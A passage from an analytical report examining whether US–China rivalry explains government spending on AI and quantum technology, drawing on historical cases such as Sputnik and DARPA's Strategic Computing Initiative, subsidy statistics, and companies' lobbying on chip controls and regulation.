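McClure's memo shows that he already wanted the money and chose the rivalry as a way to get it. But the new name and the shock of the launch came at the same time, so nobody can say which persuaded the House. Elliott was holding hearings on education when he heard about Sputnik. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, an aide recalls Elliott saying, "This is our chance to do something."

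The Eisenhower administration turned to mathematics and science partly because its plan to build classrooms had become caught up in the fight over racial segregation. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible, later recalled that this turn predated Sputnik. The law's content therefore came from existing plans, and the Soviet launch explains why it passed in 1958. Invoking a foreign rival does not reliably get a law passed, since legislators have used a similar argument for renewing the National Quantum Initiative Act since 2023 without getting it through Congress.

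### How long the Sputnik money lasted

Federal research spending peaked as a share of GDP seven years after Sputnik, long before the US rivalry with the Soviet Union ended. NASA took 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, according to the magazine Distillations, but space research was already falling as a share of all American research. The Moon landing was still three years away, and the Soviet Union did not collapse for another 25 years. The boom may have ended early partly because the space race had an unusually clear end point, and because NASA had paid for much of the expensive construction by the mid-1960s.

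The NSF's budget kept growing until 1968, but Mazuzan attributes much of the later growth to other causes. Baby boomers were reaching university, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a larger federal role in education. In the early 1970s, Congress cut or ended many of the foundation's programmes for universities.

Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025), a post on an economics blog, contrasts the response to Sputnik with the reaction to DeepSeek's January 2025 model. Federal research funding did not rise after DeepSeek as it had after Sputnik, and Trump's next budget requested less for AI research. Part of the explanation may be that a president now has far more private research to rely on than in 1957. In 1964 the federal government funded 67 percent of American research and business funded 31 percent. By 2022 the federal share had fallen to 18 percent and the business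 share had risen to 75 percent.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Strategic Computing Initiative

The second American case involved AI itself. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. A year later, possibly in response, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which covered chips, computer design and AI. DARPA tripled its spending on AI between 1984 and 1988. By 1993 it had spent about $1 billion on the whole initiative, more than twice the roughly $400 million the Japanese government spent on its project.

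*Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, presents the initiative as the work of a visionary and a salesman. Robert Kahn, the visionary, became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979 and wanted to advance the whole field together. Robert Cooper, the salesman, was the agency's director and had to win the money from Congress. Japan's project gave Cooper a timely argument, but Kahn's technical reasons for the programme did not depend on it. As with the education act, the plan came from inside the field and a foreign rival helped sell it.

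Rivalry with the Soviet Union, as well as with Japan, supported the initiative's budget. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. These would have been useful against the Soviet Union but of little use against Japan, an American ally whose challenge was commercial. A researcher who looked only at the dates of the Japanese and American projects would wrongly credit the whole budget to rivalry with Japan.

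In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI research sharply because he thought its methods had delivered too little. Americans were no less worried about Japan, and that same year Congress agreed to put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers meant to recover ground from Japanese companies. Fear of Japan was still a reason for public spending, but it was not enough to prevent cuts to a technology that had disappointed its funders. Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing a commercially successful machine.

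Countries outside the contest reacted too. Britain began the Alvey Programme in 1983, with £350 million from government and industry, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT. Both were partly responses to Japan, although neither Britain nor the Community aimed to overtake both Japan and the United States. Present-day quantum programmes are hard to interpret because a country can likewise react to a rivalry it has no hope of winning.

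### Quantum programmes outside the contest

Britain announced its national quantum programme in 2013, with £270 million over five years, and started it in 2014. This was before China published Made in China 2025 or launched the Micius satellite. The British government presented the programme as a way to turn the country's strength in physics into companies. In AI, Canada set aside C$125 million in March 2017, largely to attract and keep researchers, and Singapore announced up to S$150 million that May. All three programmes came before China published its AI plan in July 2017, so none of them can have been a reaction to it.

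The table gives the main quantum commitments of six countries and the EU, with American research spending for comparison. The third column shows each sum divided by the number of years it covers and by 2024 GDP. A figure of 85 for Britain means £85 a year for every £1 million of GDP.

| Government | Main quantum commitment | Yearly sum per million of GDP | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2.5 billion over ten years from 2024 | 85 | 15 percent of the world market by 2033 |
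| Netherlands | €615 million over seven years from 2021 | 80 | A top-three world position by 2035 |
| Singapore | S$300 million over five years from 2024 | 80 | Commercial use of earlier research |
| *United States* | *About $1 billion a year* | *35* | *Leadership, jobs and security* |
| India | ₹60 billion over eight years from 2023 | 25 | A leading position in research and industry |
| Canada | C$360 million over seven years from 2021 | 15 | Research, skilled workers and new companies |
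| European Union | €1 billion over ten years from 2018 | 5 | A competitive European industry |
| Australia | A$940 million for one company, from 2024 | 340 in total | A domestic industry and long-term growth |

Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore have each promised more than twice as much, relative to GDP, as the United States spends on quantum research. A useful laboratory costs about the same in a small country as in a large one, so small countries have to spend a larger share of GDP to take part at all, and a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that they want the technology more. The sums also cover different things. The EU figure leaves out its members' own programmes, the American one leaves out the company awards of 2026, and Canada had been funding quantum research for years before its strategy. The table also omits another £2 billion that, according to The Quantum Insider's *Nations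 at the Quantum Table*, Britain added in March 2026.

Large headline figures can mislead for these countries, as they do for China. Singapore's S$37 billion plan of February 2026 lists quantum technology as a growth area, but the money covers all kinds of research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, cites an estimate in *An Overview of National Strategies and Policies for Quantum Technologies* (2025) that governments worldwide have committed $55.7 billion since 2013. It warns that this total is based on announcements, which can include older funding and private money. The OECD's database of research grants traces only $11.2 billion from 2015 to 2023, but it covers just 19 member countries and the EU, and about half of those countries' research budgets.

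### Spending that needs no contest

These programmes can be read as evidence that governments would fund quantum technology without any race. Two OECD findings support this reading. Governments mainly invest for economic growth and national security, and funding for quantum research was already increasing before most of them wrote a formal strategy.

The OECD also identifies Covid-19 recovery spending as a cause, one unrelated to China's technological progress. European governments borrowed heavily during the pandemic to revive their economies and looked for worthwhile things to fund. Germany assigned €2 billion of its stimulus package to quantum technology, and Austria used €107 million of its recovery money. The OECD credits such funds with helping Germany, Italy and the Netherlands to formalise their quantum strategies. The US–China rivalry was intensifying at the same time, so someone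 comparing only the dates could easily mistake this spending for a response to it.

Domestic industry is another possible cause. Seskir, Koçak and Aydinoglu (2026), in *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026*, compared the dates of 28 national strategies or similar documents with the founding dates of quantum companies. In 26 of the 28 countries, at least one company predated the document. Most of these governments therefore already had a local business that could ask for support, though a single start-up would have little lobbying power.

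The same dates also give some support to the view that rivalry matters. Five of the 28 documents appeared by 2018, seven more between 2019 and 2021, and 16 from 2023 onwards, after the American chip controls of October 2022. But the technology was also improving, and by 2023 any government without a strategy could see that its neighbours had one, so imitation alone could explain the increase.

### The fear of dependence

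The other reading is that smaller countries are reacting to the rivalry because they fear depending on the US or China. Officials call their aim technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to use essential technology without relying on a foreign supplier that could cut it off. A country can achieve this while remaining far behind the leaders in the race.

In a paper for the London institute Chatham House on how military spending could change the AI race, Bego (2026) argues that governments first wanted their own AI industries for economic reasons but now increasingly want them for security. Canada's spending seems to fit this pattern. The government funded researchers in 2017, then in 2024 promised C$2 billion for computing power and called the resulting programme a "sovereign" strategy.

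In Europe, however, much of the recent fear concerns the United States. Three American companies hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. During negotiations over minerals in February 2025, the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network. Bego cites a poll from March 2026 in which 86 percent of Europeans thought Washington might suddenly restrict their access to digital services. That year the Dutch defence ministry announced that it would build its own cloud to rely less on American suppliers.

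A European government might want its own cloud for these reasons even if China and the United States were on good terms, but their rivalry makes such pressure on allies more likely. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chip-making machines by ASML, its most valuable company, after Washington pressed it to help keep the machines from China. The Dutch government had good reason to conclude that technology would be a tool of coercion for years.

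Other countries face threats closer to home. Bego connects India's effort to build its own military technology partly to its recent conflict with Pakistan, and South Korea's to the threat from North Korea. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as ten years earlier, and a growing share of this money goes to new technology, including AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more obvious cause of the increase than anything China did. These cases fit Taylor's theory of creative insecurity, in which exposed states innovate because of the threats they face.

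More quantum companies have taken up defence-funded work over time. Of the 1,092 companies Seskir and colleagues studied, 8.0 percent showed evidence of military work in their earliest records, and 38.2 percent showed it in their current or most recent activities. Some of the rise may reflect better records or a greater willingness to advertise such work. But the rise suggests that a programme begun for economic reasons can later acquire a military purpose, so a government's reasons for starting it may not explain why the funding continues.

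Governments' purchases are a better test of the two readings than their statements. A government that feared dependence on the United States should pay for technology it controls. Israel did this in August 2026, when it invited bids for a quantum computer built from Israeli technologies. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister who is now on the board of an Israeli quantum company, told The Quantum Insider that he sees quantum computing as "a matter of national sovereignty".

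The Australian and Queensland governments, by contrast, put their A$940 million into PsiQuantum, a company founded in the United States that will build its machine near Brisbane. Singapore will host a computer made by Quantinuum, whose main base is in the United States. Hosting the machine gives a government some control, and Australia also received shares, but both decisions look more like attempts to gain expertise and jobs from American technology than attempts to escape dependence on it. Fear of dependence explains Israel's project and the Dutch defence cloud much better than it explains these decisions.

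### Few cases, and connected ones

Sputnik and the Fifth Generation are well known partly because large American programmes came after them. Looking only at such cases makes foreign scares seem more effective at raising spending than they are. Alarms, even about nuclear weapons, evidently do not always bring money for basic research. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the United States was at war in Korea by the following year, but when the NSF asked for almost $15 million for 1952, Congress provided less than a quarter of it.

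Comparisons between present-day countries have a similar bias, because researchers collect strategies that governments have written and so miss the governments that considered a quantum programme and decided against it. Those cases could show whether a country lacked a foreign threat, a local industry or spare money.

The countries are not independent tests of whether the race explains investment. American scientists cited the British and European programmes when they asked Congress for an American one in 2017, and Britain's Alvey Programme copied parts of a Japanese idea. If governments imitate one another, 28 national strategies may reflect only a few separate decisions. Britain's early start is good evidence that a country can begin a quantum programme without a US–China race. It is much weaker evidence of how large the American budget would be without China, because the United States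 has far larger armed forces and intelligence agencies than Britain's, and they would want codebreaking machines whoever the rival was.

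## Statistical studies of who gets subsidies and when

Statistical studies draw on thousands or millions of smaller decisions, such as whether a particular company received a grant in a particular year, while histories of Sputnik or the Fifth Generation project offer only a handful of cases. The larger number of observations lets researchers compare companies that are alike in most respects but differ in how directly they compete with China. But researchers have to infer officials' motives from who got money and when.

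### American subsidies and China's priority industries

The most relevant American study is Lin and Zhu's *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy* (2025). They matched Subsidy Tracker, a database of government support for companies, with a commercial database of company records. Their sample covers large American firms from 2010 to 2021 and contains about 2.48 million firm-years (one firm in one year). Firms received a federal subsidy in 8,650 of these, or 0.35 percent.

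Loans, grants and tax credits are too different to add together, so Lin and Zhu recorded only whether a firm received any subsidy in a given year. A small loan guarantee counts the same as a billion-dollar grant. The results can therefore show which firms the government favoured, but not whether rivalry with China increased the total amount of subsidies.

Lin and Zhu used logistic regression, in a version suited to rare events. The equation has the form

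log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that a firm gets a subsidy, p/(1 − p) is the odds, and each x is a characteristic of the firm or its location. When a characteristic goes from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the odds rises by b, which multiplies the odds by eᵇ. This multiplier is the odds ratio, and a value of 1 means no difference. The last column below gives the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the study's standard errors.

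| Characteristic of the firm | Coefficient (b) | Odds ratio (eᵇ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an industry that Made in China 2025 prioritises | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.3–2.1 |
| Lobbying ties to Democrats | 0.60 | 1.82 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Lobbying ties to Republicans | 0.79 | 2.20 | 1.8–2.6 |
| In a military industry | 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.8–1.5 |
| In a swing district | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.9–1.2 |

Suppose a firm has the average chance of a subsidy, 35 in 10,000. Moving it into one of China's priority industries would multiply its odds by 1.65, raising its chance to about 58 in 10,000. That is a large relative difference, but more than 99 percent of such firms would still get no subsidy in a given year.

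Lin and Zhu conclude that the government directs subsidies partly to counter China's plan. But their measure is a fixed list of industry codes, so it can't show a response to the plan. A computer maker counts as a competitor of Made in China 2025 in both 2010 and 2020, although China only published the plan in 2015. If American agencies had favoured these industries equally throughout the period, the odds ratio would still be 1.65.

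To test for a response, researchers would have to let the effect change over time. If the odds ratio rose from 1.3 before the plan to 2.1 afterwards, the plan might explain the increase, but if it was 1.65 in both periods, there would be no increase to explain. They could also divide the data at 2018, when American officials used the plan to justify tariffs. Lin and Zhu report neither comparison.

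American agencies could also have favoured these industries for reasons unrelated to China. The list covers 43 industries, by the codes in the study's appendix, including software, medicines, steel and farm machinery. Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Industrial Policy* that governments, especially in rich countries, tend to support sectors in which they are already strong exporters. China chose many of its priorities to catch up with rich countries in such sectors, so the two governments could have supported the same industries without reacting to each other. Lin and Zhu control for whether the United States has a comparative advantage in an industry, which weakens this explanation. But their control only sorts industries into two groups, so it can miss differences within each.

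The result for military industries is only weak evidence against a security motive. Of the 43 industries on the Chinese list, 28 are also on the military list, so the two effects are hard to separate. The military list is also very broad and includes hospitals, school buses and independent artists. Lin and Zhu point out that the subsidy data leave out the Defense Department, which mostly supports its suppliers by buying from them.

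Political connections matter at least as much as China's priorities in these results. Lin and Zhu count a firm as tied to a party in a given year if it lobbied on a bill sponsored by one of that party's legislators, and they average this over five years. The odds ratio of 2.20 therefore compares a firm that lobbied on Republican bills in all five years with one that never did. For a firm that lobbied on them in only one of the five years, the ratio would be about 1.17. If the effects of the two parties simply combine, a firm with full ties to both would have four times the odds of a firm with none.

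Company size might explain part of this. Very big companies lobby more and have more staff to apply for subsidies, but Lin and Zhu could only divide firms into "large" and "very large". The "very large" category starts at about $130 million in revenue, so it includes some mid-sized manufacturers as well as the country's biggest companies. Still, the result supports the interest-group theory at least as well as the other results support the rivalry claim. Whether a firm was in a swing district made no clear difference, so there is little sign that politicians used these subsidies to win close elections.

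Lin and Zhu's measure of Chinese import competition does change from year to year. Firms in more exposed places were more likely to receive subsidies, but doubling the exposure raised the odds by only about 1 percent. Even this small effect may not necessarily reflect rivalry with China, because legislators have reason to help a town that is losing factories to imports from any country. Comparing the effect with that of imports from Mexico would help separate the two motives.

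### Counting measures in China, Europe and the United States

Other researchers count government measures instead of companies. Their main source is Global Trade Alert, a monitoring group that records measures favouring domestic firms over foreign ones. Together with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), it built the New Industrial Policy Observatory. The observatory includes a measure if the government cited one of several motives for it, such as national security or climate change, or if it affects a product listed as strategic.

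*Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) uses this database to compare China, the European Union and the United States from 2009 to 2024. The number of selective measures averaged about 1,100 a year until 2019, then rose to about 1,800 in 2020 and 2021 and later to nearly 1,900, with no drop after the pandemic. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 total for 75 countries was 2.5 times the pre-pandemic average.

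The timing fits several causes. In *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) tested for when the trend changed most clearly and found November 2019. This was more than a year after the first American tariffs on China and about three years before the chip controls, but only a few months before governments began their pandemic spending. They name Covid-19 and worries about dependence on geopolitically distant suppliers as important triggers. Such a test cannot show how much each cause contributed.

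The counts also depend heavily on what researchers include. *The United States as an Active Industrial Policy Nation* (Ju, Li and Wei, 2025) examined every act of Congress and presidential order from 1973 to 2022. Using essentially the same definition as Global Trade Alert, it found about four times as many American industrial policies since 2008. It also found that the United States had pursued such policies under both parties throughout the period, starting long before Chinese technology became a concern. This supports the label claim for industrial policy in general, but not for any particular increase.

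Studies of China disagree about the trend. Martín Espejo finds a sharp rise in Chinese measures around 2020. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) uses 3.3 million documents from central, provincial and city governments. According to Evenett and colleagues' summary, it finds that the number of new policies rose until 2017 or 2018 and then levelled off or fell slightly. If so, the number of new Chinese policies each year stopped growing at about the time American pressure began. Both findings could be right, because Global Trade Alert's Chinese records consist largely of subsidies that companies report having received, and officials could have given more subsidies under existing policies.

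The update *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) gives figures on what governments subsidise, which are more useful for testing the rivalry claim. The table shows the share of subsidies that covered at least one advanced technology product or "dual-use" item (one with both civilian and military uses).

| Share of subsidies covering strategic products | 2009–16 | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2025–26 |
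|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 57% | 76% | 76% |
| China | 85% | 90% or more | 90% or more | 98% |
| European Union | 50% | 50% or less | 50% or less | 70% |

The American share rose sharply in the years when Washington imposed tariffs on China and restricted sales to Huawei. That rise is better evidence for the rivalry claim than Lin and Zhu's fixed list, because it shows a change at about the right time. China's share was already 85 percent before the American controls, and its chip fund also predated them.

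Climate policy accounts for some of the later American subsidies. By 2023–24, more than half of American subsidies in the database went to low-carbon technology and about three-quarters covered strategic products, so at least a quarter must have done both. A subsidy for a battery factory can count as strategic even if its supporters cared only about the climate. Supporters may also have worried about China's dominance in batteries, and the count cannot separate the two concerns.

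The database counts measures rather than dollars, so these percentages don't show how much money governments spent. It also leaves out subsidies for ordinary products unless the government gave one of the listed motives. The American government may therefore have moved a smaller or larger share of its subsidy budget towards strategic products than the table suggests.

### What governments do in the name of security

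The reasons governments give have also changed. From 2009 to 2016, the United States most often cited competitiveness. In 2020–22, it cited national security or geopolitics for more than a third of the measures with a stated motive, and that share rose again in 2023–24. China's main reason remained competitiveness throughout, although security became more common after 2020.

But Martín Espejo finds that governments give security reasons much more often for restrictions on trade than for subsidies. Most American export controls with a stated motive after 2020 cited national security. Evenett and colleagues looked at the same relationship from the other side, asking what kinds of measure governments adopted for each motive in 75 jurisdictions. Their table has no separate figure for security subsidies in the text, but the other categories leave room for only a few:

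| Stated motive | Domestic subsidies, 2009–19 | Domestic subsidies, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 89% | 92% |
| Supply-chain resilience | 82% | 76% |
| Competitiveness | 63% | 75% |
| National security or geopolitics | about 6% at most | about 10% at most |

Export controls cost the treasury very little, so a government can become much more worried about China and respond mainly by restricting trade, without spending much more. Treating every security measure as evidence of a spending race would therefore exaggerate the effect of rivalry on budgets. Subsidies more often come with arguments about competitiveness and reliable supplies, which can reflect rivalry but also shortages or the wish for growth.

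The rise in security measures is also not entirely a response to China. Evenett and colleagues count sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine as geopolitical measures, which added to the total after 2022. Each measure counts once, so dozens of minor sanctions can add more to the total than one very expensive subsidy.

The data on motives are somewhat uncertain. People recorded the motives for measures from 2023 onwards. For measures from 2009 to 2022, Evenett and colleagues used a language model trained on the 2023 records. In tests, about 90 percent of the measures that the model labelled as security measures were in fact security measures. But the test measures came from 2023, and officials may have described similar policies differently ten years earlier. Even a perfect classification would record only the motives officials stated, so if they began to justify the same policy differently,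 the data would show a change of motive.

### Whether one subsidy provokes another

If rivalry raises spending, a subsidy in one country should often lead to a subsidy in another. Martín Espejo measured how often one of the three economies subsidised a product within twelve months of another doing so. Between 2009 and 2016, roughly one-third to two-thirds of subsidies followed a foreign one in this way. After 2020 the share was frequently above 60 to 80 percent, especially when China or the United States had subsidised the product first.

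In *Carbon Copies*, Evenett and Martín Espejo (2024) found a similar pattern in 3,209 subsidies for low-carbon products since 2017. The EU almost always introduced a subsidy of its own within two years of an American or Chinese measure. The United States responded less often, but at least 60 percent of the time. They also considered what evidence would suggest that the pattern was a coincidence.

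Interpreting these rates requires an estimate of how often American subsidies would follow Chinese ones by chance. Suppose China subsidises a product at random, on average seven times in ten years, and the United States ignores this. The chance that China has subsidised the product at least once in any given twelve months is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50 percent, so about half of all American subsidies for that product would follow a Chinese one within a year. If China increased its subsidies by 70 percent, roughly the rise in Martín Espejo's count of all measures after 2019, that share would rise to 1 − e^(−1.19), or about 70 percent, even if the United States still ignored China. Martín Espejo gives no such baseline, so the published rates cannot show how much of the increase is a reaction.

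Another check would be to compare the number of American subsidies introduced in the year before a Chinese subsidy with the number introduced in the year after. If American officials are reacting to China, the second number should be higher. If the numbers are similar, the two governments are probably interested in the same products for their own reasons.

Common shocks can make governments act at nearly the same time. Many subsidised medical products during the pandemic and chips during the chip shortage, and spent on energy after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government that finishes its paperwork first will look as if the others followed it. Jakubik and colleagues count at least 305 industrial policy measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months, including energy export bans and subsidies for green products. In a study that considered only dates,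 many of these measures would look like reactions to one another, although the shock had raised Richardson's g and not k.

Regression can control for some of these shocks. Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) found in *The return of industrial policy in data* that governments were more likely to act in sectors where other governments had already done so, which they saw as a sign of tit-for-tat. They also found that industrial policy was related to domestic politics and economic conditions, and they called these regressions exploratory.

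In their 2025 study, Evenett and colleagues used a stricter method. They explained the change in a country's measures for a product in a given year partly by the measures of other countries, while controlling for three things: anything that affected the product everywhere that year, anything that affected the whole country that year, and the country's lasting preference for the product. A worldwide chip shortage falls under the first control, and a national election under the second. The estimates for successive seven-year periods changed sign:

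| Period | Link with other countries' measures |
|---|---|
| 2009–15 | −0.31 |
| 2014–20 | −0.38 |
| 2015–21 | +0.16 |
| 2017–23 | +0.45 |

A negative number means governments gave less support to products that other governments were already supporting, and a positive number means they gave more. Evenett and colleagues see the change as a sign of renewed tit-for-tat, but some of their other results weaken this interpretation. When they split the data at 2020 and estimated effects separately for rich and poorer countries, the link after 2020 was close to zero and not statistically significant for either group. So the positive link appears in periods that span 2020, but not in the years after 2020 alone.

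Their results by motive support the same conclusion. For measures that governments justified by security or supply-chain resilience, the link was positive before and after 2020, but smaller afterwards. For measures justified by climate or competitiveness, it was negative in both periods. These regressions include tariffs and export controls as well as subsidies, so even a positive link would not necessarily mean that governments were outspending one another.

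A more technical limitation is that the estimate depends mainly on a few large exporters. In a given year, every country faces nearly the same set of foreign measures for a product. The figure differs between countries only because each country's own measures and exports are left out, which hardly changes the figure for a small exporter. The controls can also fail to account for a shock that hurts some countries more than others, such as a chip shortage that mostly harms carmaking countries.

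The evidence that governments respond to dependence is somewhat stronger. Evenett and colleagues measured the extent to which each country's imports of a product came from geopolitically distant countries, judging distance by votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Rich countries gave more support to products that they bought from such countries, both before and after 2020. This fits a fear of relying on rivals, but the pattern was no stronger after 2020, so it doesn't explain the increase in industrial policy since then.

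A government can also respond to a rival's subsidy without spending money, by raising import barriers. By 2023–24, more than half of import barriers in several of Martín Espejo's pairings came within a year of a foreign subsidy for the same product. Some of these matches may again be due to chance. But if some of the barriers were reactions, counting only subsidies would miss part of the rivalry, while counting every reaction would overstate the rivalry's effect on public spending.

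### How far the results apply to AI and quantum computing

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for AI or quantum computing. Lin and Zhu's industry codes would group a maker of quantum computers with makers of office computers, or perhaps with research companies of every kind. Evenett and colleagues report that Global Trade Alert has extended its monitoring to AI and quantum technology. This will help future researchers, but closer monitoring may account for part of any rise in the number of recorded measures.

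The results apply best to chips, which are physical products with their own trade codes and which all three economies subsidise. They also have some bearing on the Commerce Department's 2026 quantum awards, because these went to companies. Lin and Zhu's findings are a reason to examine the recipients' political connections, but the data end in 2021, before the CHIPS and Science Act, and agencies may choose companies differently when they have tens of billions of dollars to distribute.

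The studies provide much less evidence about research budgets. Lin and Zhu's federal data omit the NSF and the Defense Department, two of the main funders of AI and quantum research. Global Trade Alert tracks measures that help domestic firms against foreign ones, which an ordinary university grant usually does not do directly. When the studies do cover AI policies, the stated purpose is not always security. Juhász and colleagues use Germany's AI strategy as an example of industrial policy because its stated aims included competitiveness.

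Applying the same methods to yearly budgets would not solve the problem, because the consistent American series for quantum research starts in 2019. That gives researchers only a few observations, and many possible causes changed over the same years. Individual research grants would provide far more data. Researchers could identify quantum computing topics in which a Chinese team had announced an unexpected advance, then check whether American agencies increased funding for those topics more than for similar ones. General enthusiasm for quantum computing would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison.

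However, a Chinese advance, like AlphaGo's victories, would also show that a topic is promising. Researchers would therefore need to compare how American agencies respond to Chinese advances and to equally important ones from Germany or Japan. A much stronger response to the Chinese advances would probably be due to rivalry, while roughly equal responses would probably mean that the agencies were following the science.

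## Who promotes the race framing, and what else it is used to obtain

Statistical studies can link lobbying to subsidies, but they don't record what companies tell officials. For its 2026 article on the race framing, Transformer collected much of the evidence on this from testimony, advertisements, company submissions and interviews. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 academic paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim (Transformer's editor) and two others.

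These writers are not neutral. Ó hÉigeartaigh was already a leading critic of the race framing. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has also funded CSET and RAND. The Transformer article lists both among the groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's AI policy towards China. Transformer discloses the connection, and readers can check its quotations against the original documents, but other writers might have chosen different examples.

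### What the companies asked for

The companies and campaign groups in the article used China to argue for very different things, most of which would cost the Treasury little:

| Who asked | Request | Argument about China | Public money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Palantir | More military spending on AI | China will dominate if it adopts AI faster | Yes |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Some, for government purchases |
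| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China must not build powerful AI first | Very little |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | America wins by spreading its technology | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California safety bill | The bill would hand China the lead | None |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws | State laws would let China surge ahead | None |

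If the race argument works, much of its effect should appear in laws and regulations, where a study of budgets would miss it.

The clearest requests for money concern defence. In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. No published budget could support a ratio that exact. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Wang's testimony can't have caused Scale's deal or the Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI for 2024, because both came before it. He made the argument again the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, in a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

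OpenAI made a similar argument years earlier. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch. OpenAI instead raised billions from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

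In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its comments on the coming AI Action Plan. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes its description of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote more mildly of a "global AI competition". The July plan promised faster construction, fewer rules and more government use of AI, much as OpenAI had asked, but did not adopt OpenAI's request on copyright.

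The overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI's arguments persuaded anyone. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his new term, almost two months before OpenAI sent its submission. Several of the officials involved also came from the industry. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, Sriram Krishnan a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks an investor in Palantir, Meta and Amazon. They may have agreed with the companies before reading any submissions.

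Quantum companies rely more on public money, so more of their appeals to Congress have been requests for funding. The optics societies and firms that proposed a national programme in 2017 pointed to both Chinese and European spending. They had to ask for a sum and compete with other claims on the budget, whereas a company opposing a safety law only has to stop it from passing.

Invoking China has not always secured legislation or money in Washington, although Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, told Transformer that one can "attach the word China to anything" there and get it done. Since the quantum act expired in 2023, its supporters have invoked China without getting it renewed, and Congress gave the NSF little more than half of what it had authorised for 2025.

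People in government also promote the race framing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. These officials may have wanted to influence the coverage, but background conversations are better evidence of sincere belief than speeches. However, their best-known measure against China's AI, the chip controls of October 2022, needed little public money.

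### Opposite requests about chips

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports tighter chip controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he described a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies.

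Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks made a similar case while advising Trump on AI. In this view, it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

Both positions suit the companies that hold them, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales. But the two sides also disagree about what winning means. If AGI is close and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, denying China chips for even a few years could be decisive. If the winner is the country whose technology the rest of the world uses, each sale of American chips helps. Phenomenal World (2025) adds that Washington moved towards the second view partly because American technology companies had reached the limits of what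 they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls while the race language stayed much the same. Biden tightened the controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia's access to Trump did not prevent this, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the president's trip to Beijing that May, according to Fudan University. But by November Nvidia's board was investigating Huang, so the restrictions don't prove that Anthropic had won the argument.

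Officials' belief in a race was not enough to predict which chip policy they would choose. The belief makes it harder to argue that China's progress doesn't matter, but it leaves open whether to sell chips, withhold them or pay for more research. Those choices depend on what officials expect from AGI, which companies they listen to and what else is happening in Washington.

Nvidia's argument also depends on Chinese customers wanting its chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, allowing sales does not guarantee that China will depend on American chips. But Bessent was defending the administration's restrictions, and Chinese buyers may be avoiding the H200 because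 they expect US policy to change again.

### Lighter regulation

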